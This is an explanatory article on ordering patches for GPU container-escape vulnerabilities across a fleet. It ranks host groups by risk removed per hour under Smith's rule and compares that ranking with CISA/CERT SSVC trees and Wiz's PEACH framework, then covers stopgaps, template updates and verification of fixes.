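Leaving a job half finished and returning to it later doesn't help in this problem either, even if resuming it takes no extra time, according to *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and colleagues, 2020). This assumes the team knows about every job at the start, so a newly announced flaw can be a good reason to interrupt one.

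### The order for the example fleet

Sorting by r/h gives the order D, A, C, B, E, F.

| Group | Finished after | Risk × hours |
|---|---|---|
| D | 4 hours | 32.0 |
| A | 44 hours | 880.0 |
| C | 54 hours | 43.2 |
| B | 94 hours | 188.0 |
| E | 102 hours | 5.1 |
| F | 132 hours | 15.8 |
| Total | | 1,164 |

The operator divides the total by the working hours in a month, about 173, to get an expected loss of 6.7 points for this order.

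Other plausible orders do worse:

| What the team does first | Order | Total | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk removed per hour | D, A, C, B, E, F | 1,164 | |
| Internet-facing group, then as above | E, D, A, C, B, F | 1,406 | 21% more |
| Greatest risk, ignoring hours | A, D, B, C, F, E | 1,417 | 22% more |
| Shortest job | D, E, C, F, A, B | 2,160 | 86% more |
| Least risk removed per hour | F, E, B, C, A, D | 3,848 | 3.3 times as much |

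Patching by public exposure would move E to the front and increase total risk. E would be finished 94 hours sooner, but its risk is so small that this lowers the total by only about 5. Groups D, A, C and B would each wait another eight hours, which adds 246.

Putting the riskiest group first without considering how many hours each fix takes is about as bad. Doing A before D makes D wait 40 more hours, which adds 320 to the total risk, while doing D first makes A wait only four more hours, which adds 80. A quick fix to a fairly dangerous group is therefore often the best place to start.

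#### Several teams and partly finished groups

The example treats a group as exposed until the team has patched its last host. In practice, each host is safe once it is patched. Counting exposure host by host lowers every total but doesn't change the best order, provided the hosts in a group are alike. If some of A's nodes hold an administrator's key to the whole cluster, the operator should treat them as a separate group, since they have a higher b and will probably move ahead of the others.

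With more than one team, the simplest approach is for each team to take the next job on the list when it finishes its current one. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) cites a classic result that, with this approach, the total can reach about 1.21 times the best possible, even when every estimate is exact.

A second team also helps less if it takes separate jobs than if both teams work on each group together. In the example, taking separate jobs would reduce the total from 1,164 to 963, because A still takes one team 40 hours. Working together would reduce it to 582 if the teams didn't slow each other down.

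### What if the probabilities are wrong?

Nobody knows these probabilities. The tests by Nanos and colleagues don't help here, because they didn't measure how often customers upload hostile images. An operator can estimate h from earlier upgrades, but p will remain mostly a guess.

The operator doesn't need accurate probabilities to get the order right. If every p is ten times too high, every ratio is too, and the order stays the same. Errors matter only when they change which group has the higher ratio.

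In the example, most of the gaps between ratios are large. D's ratio is four times A's, A's is about six times C's, and B's is eight times E's. If a single ratio is wrong by a factor of three, only C and B, or E and F, can change places. Putting those pairs in the wrong order would add less than 3% to the total, because their ratios are close.

If the errors are larger, with one group's ratio three times too high and its neighbour's three times too low, any neighbouring pair could be in the wrong order. Even then, A would stay ahead of B, and both would stay ahead of F.

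Ayalon and Cohen give a general limit on how much inaccurate time estimates can worsen a schedule made with Smith's rule. They define α as the largest factor of overestimation multiplied by the largest factor of underestimation. With one team, the total is at most √α times the best possible. If some jobs are estimated at twice their true hours and others at half, α is 4 and the total is at most double the best possible.

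The same limit applies to errors in risk, since the rule uses only the ratio r/h. If each ratio could be up to three times too high or too low, α is 9 and the total is at most three times the best. This limit holds even for the worst possible fleet, and most fleets would come much closer to the best total.

Errors in estimated hours matter as much as errors in estimated risk. If the operator can replace B's VMs from an updated template instead of patching each one, the job might take 8 hours instead of 40. B's ratio would then rise from 0.05 to 0.25, moving it ahead of C even though its risk is unchanged.

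### When new facts change the order

#### A published VM escape

Suppose someone publishes a flaw that lets code in a VM take over the physical host, and B's physical hosts have it. The VM no longer stops the attack, so B's q rises from 0.1 to 1. B's risk becomes 20 and its ratio 0.5, the same as A's. The operator can then fix A and B in either order, after D.

Patching B's physical hosts would restore the barrier, so the operator should rank that job too. The formula works for it if r stands for the risk a job removes rather than the group's total risk. The patch would bring B's risk back down from 20 to 2, so r is 18. If the work takes 30 hours, the ratio is 0.6, and the physical hosts should come before A. B's toolkit update can then return to its old place behind C.

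#### A flaw in the model server

The figures so far assume a hostile image. Suppose instead that a flaw lets an attacker attack E's model server by sending it a request, as the vLLM flaw did. The server accepts requests from the public, so p might be 0.5. With q still 1 and b still 50, the risk is 25. Deploying a fixed image takes 8 hours, so the ratio of risk to hours is 3.1, and E moves from fifth place to first.

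E's public address hardly mattered for a toolkit flaw but puts E at the top of the list for this one, so an operator can't rank its machines once and reuse the list for every CVE. The hours and losses may stay much the same, but the operator has to estimate p again for each attack route.

If the news arrives while the team is working on A, the team should usually switch to E. Hosts in A that already have the fix stay protected, and each further hour on A removes less risk than an hour on E. If stopping an upgrade halfway would leave a cluster unstable, the team should reach a safe stopping point first.

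### Four questions instead of probabilities

An operator who doesn't trust any of these guesses can rank the groups by asking four questions in order, using each later question only to break ties left by the earlier ones.

| Question | Most urgent | Less urgent | Least urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the image? | Any outsider | Employees, from public sources | Only the operator |
| Who shares the host? | Other customers | Other teams in the same company | Nobody |
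| What barrier remains after an escape? | None | A VM whose host has a known escape flaw | A VM with no known way out |
| What secrets are in reach? | Keys to other hosts or to customers' accounts | Keys to a single service | None |

If two groups have the same answers to all four questions, the shorter job goes first. This follows from Smith's rule, because when two jobs remove the same risk, the shorter one removes more risk per hour.

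In the example fleet, groups A, B and D come before the rest because outsiders choose their images. B is third because each of its VMs belongs to one customer, while A's hosts serve several customers at once and D's runners handle many people's submissions. A and D also have no barrier beyond the container, and both may hold powerful keys. They tie, so D goes first because it is the shorter job.

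C is next because employees choose its images from public sources. E and F run only the operator's images. If their remaining answers also match, E goes before F because it takes less time to fix.

The resulting order is D, A, B, C, E, F. It differs from the numerical order only in putting B before C, which raises the total by 1%, from 1,164 to 1,176, under the invented numbers. The gap could be wider for a different fleet, but an operator may well prefer a slightly worse order that colleagues can check without debating whether p should be 0.02 or 0.05.

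This version considers the length of a job only to break ties, so a huge upgrade near the top could hold up several quick ones unless the operator splits it into smaller groups. It also puts secrets last, although a single key can endanger the whole fleet. If an internal cluster holds a key that can replace the images on the public GPU service, an attacker who takes over the cluster can also attack the service. Removing that key is usually much quicker than upgrading a cluster, so the operator should do it before starting on the list.

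### How published schemes compare

#### SSVC's deployer tree

CISA's directive uses a tree with no question about how much damage an attack would do to the organisation. CERT/CC also publishes a more general SSVC tree for deployers, the organisations that install patches on their own systems, and this one does ask about damage. It has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known attack, a public example of how to carry one out, or evidence of real attacks?
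- **System exposure:** is the machine's exposure small, controlled or open?
- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- **Human impact:** is the harm to safety and to the organisation's work low, medium, high or very high?

Each of the 72 combinations of answers has one of four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for routine maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means putting everyone on the fix and, if necessary, pausing normal operations.

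The next table applies the tree to NVIDIAScape, for which Wiz has published an example attack. The ratings are judgement calls. A machine counts as open if any outsider can supply its images.

| Group | Exposure | Automatable? | Human impact | Priority now | Priority after real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | Yes | High | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| B | Controlled | Yes | High | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
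| C | Controlled | No | Medium | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| D | Open | Yes | High | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| E | Small | No | Medium | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| F | Small | No | Medium | Scheduled | Scheduled |

A and D come first here too. The tree also counts B's VMs as protection, because CERT/CC's definition of "controlled" covers flaws that an attacker has to combine with others. But the tree doesn't include hours of work, and it gives four of the six groups the same priority.

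Small changes in the answers can also lead an analyst to underestimate the danger to A. CERT/CC defines exposure mostly by network access, and its examples of "small" exposure include a "local service or program", which describes the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. An analyst who took that example literally would rate A's exposure as small and leave the fix until routine maintenance.

Using CISA's outdated answer for exploitation would also move A to "scheduled", even if A's exposure is open. Rating A's human impact as medium would do the same. The choice between medium and high depends partly on whether the operator counts financial harm to customers as a safety impact, which the scheme allows.

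Operators can adapt the tree. CERT/CC advises choosing the questions carefully, because each one adds to the information that analysts have to gather. For container escapes, the most useful change would be to replace the system exposure question with one about who picks the image. CISA also has its own general tree, and its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists the tree's five inputs. Two of them, how widely an organisation's essential work depends on the product and the effect on public well-being, would not separate A from B.

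#### Wiz's PEACH framework

Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* describes a method for reviewing how well a cloud service keeps its customers apart. The reviewer determines how complex the customer-facing part of the service is, whether customers share it, what kind of barrier separates them, and how strong that barrier is in practice.

These come close to the four questions above. Complexity matters because more complex services are more likely to have flaws. A form for entering data is simple, while a service that runs any image a customer supplies is about as complex as they get. Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* says a well-hardened VM suits a service of any complexity. A container is usually enough for a simple service but not for a complex one. Under PEACH, A's design would therefore rate worse than B's even before anyone had found a flaw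 in either.

The name PEACH stands for the five factors that determine a barrier's strength:

- Privilege: tenants and hosts have only the rights they need.
- Encryption: each tenant's data and logs have their own key.
- Authentication: each tenant uses its own key or certificate to communicate with the control systems.
- Connectivity: hosts can't contact one another unless someone has approved it.
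- Hygiene: hosts hold no leftover secrets, tools or logs that would help an attacker reach other tenants.

Wiz's main example shows why an operator should check these factors before giving a VM a low q. In 2021 its researchers found ChaosDB, a set of weaknesses in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. Customers could write and run code in a web page called a notebook. As far as Wiz could tell, each notebook ran in a container inside a VM, the group B design.

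That should have been a strong arrangement, but the VM had access to an administrator's certificate that other customers' systems also used. The service encrypted different customers' keys with the same key. The network restrictions applied only inside the container, so the researchers could change them after gaining greater privileges there. They were able to retrieve and decrypt other customers' credentials.

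An operator who knew only that the container ran inside a VM might have set q at 0.1 and put the service near the end of the queue, when q was actually close to 1. In the four-question version, the question about secrets would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had still asked it after noting the VM.

PEACH can't produce a patching order by itself. Wiz's *Resources* describes the framework as a model of one threat, unauthorised access between tenants, for use within a wider review. It doesn't cover an attack on a company's own research cluster, and it has no measure of hours or deadlines. It is best used here to estimate q and b before any patch is urgent.

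### From the list to the machines

An operator who knows what each group contains can sort the groups in minutes. The other steps take longer, but some of them reduce risk far more than perfecting the order would.

#### Find the versions that are running

A supplier can say which versions a patch fixes, but only the operator can find out where those versions are installed. The operator's list of installed versions should cover each component separately. When Nanos and colleagues tested Azure's Kubernetes service, runC and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit met their minimum versions, but the GPU driver didn't.

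The audit tool from Nanos and colleagues takes a few minutes to compare a machine with a list of minimum versions, which they update daily from suppliers' bulletins. It can check only what a customer of the cluster could see, so a provider also has to check its own control systems, network cards and storage.

A version number can wrongly suggest that a system is vulnerable or that it's safe. Red Hat says its RHEL AI product isn't vulnerable to NVIDIAScape because it doesn't use the faulty hook, although the toolkit versions Red Hat mentions include some that NVIDIA lists as vulnerable. Tenable warns that its check for the flaw, *Amazon Linux 2023 : nvidia-container, nvidia-container-toolkit (ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125)*, relies only on the version number the software reports. For the groups near the top of the list, the operator should also check which hooks run and in which mode.

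#### Apply stopgaps everywhere at once

A stopgap is usually a settings change that an operator can send to every host quickly. Suppose one exists for every group in the example, takes half an hour per group and removes 90% of the risk. If the team applies all six before patching anything, the total falls by 87%, from 1,164 to 146. By comparison, choosing the best order instead of putting E first saves only 17%.

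The reduction depends on the stopgap working on every host. The stopgap for NVIDIAScape may not protect older hosts in CDI mode, and Red Hat offers no stopgap for CVE-2026-24260, the toolkit flaw from July 2026.

CERT/CC points out that a firewall rule used as a stopgap protects a system only until someone changes the rule. The operator should record each stopgap and keep the permanent fix on the list. The operator should also rank the groups again by the remaining risk. For example, if the stopgap works on every group except A, then A becomes more urgent than D.

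#### Stop untrusted jobs on the worst hosts

If no stopgap exists, the operator can still reduce p by temporarily refusing to run untrusted images. In the example, A and D account for 28 of the fleet's 31 points of monthly risk, so pausing outsiders' jobs on those two groups would remove about 90% of the risk before the team patches any hosts.

How much the operator has to stop depends on the flaw. Attackers exploit NVIDIAScape when a container starts, so jobs that are already running can continue. The operator has to close a Kubernetes node to new work and also prevent restarts, because the vulnerable hook runs again whenever the node replaces a crashed container. With a flaw in the GPU driver, a program that is already running can exploit it, so the operator would have to end the untrusted jobs.

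Pausing jobs costs money and annoys customers, and few providers could do it for the 44 hours that D and A take in the example. A provider might instead pause only new accounts, or move customers with a long payment history to hosts that already have the fix. These measures lower p, but not to zero, because attackers can use stolen accounts.

#### Patch in order

The team should update the template for new hosts before patching existing ones. Otherwise, a cluster that adds machines automatically will keep bringing the flaw back. This applies to managed services too. When CVE-2024-0132 became public, AWS (2024) released new templates for GPU hosts in two of its container services. It told customers to switch to them, and those who did nothing kept the old toolkit.

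The team should then test the patch on a few machines. A delay at the start holds up every group, so each hour of testing adds about 31 to the example's total. Two hours would add 62, or roughly 5%, which is a reasonable trade for avoiding a faulty update on hundreds of shared hosts. Group D is good for testing because it comes first anyway and its short jobs are easy to rerun if something breaks.

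Within a group, the team can patch idle hosts immediately and close busy ones to new work while their jobs finish. The team can start on the next group during the wait, so h should count the hours the team spends working, not the hours hosts spend finishing jobs.

#### Verify the fix

A host can still be vulnerable after an upgrade finishes without errors, because someone may have missed a node or an old setting may have survived. To check, an operator can run a harmless test attack, like the one Nanos and colleagues used for NVIDIAScape, on every host in groups A and D and on a sample of hosts in each of the other groups.

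Verification also includes checking for signs that someone exploited the flaw before the fix. On hosts where outsiders picked the images, the operator may also have to replace the secrets, and should include that time in h.

#### Rank again when the facts change

Smith's rule works just as well on the jobs that remain, so the operator can sort them again at any time. These events justify doing so:

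- Someone publishes a working attack, or CISA adds the flaw to KEV.
- A flaw appears in a barrier that the ranking relied on, such as a hypervisor.
- A group gets a new use, for example when a company rents out spare training machines to customers.
- A job takes much longer or shorter than expected.

A group that the team has finished can also return to the list. CERT/CC warns that an update, a rollback or a new installation of old software can bring back a fixed flaw. Wiz advises repeating its isolation review before every major release, since services tend to drift from their original design. An operator who keeps the answers to the four questions up to date can produce a first ranking within minutes of the next announcement.
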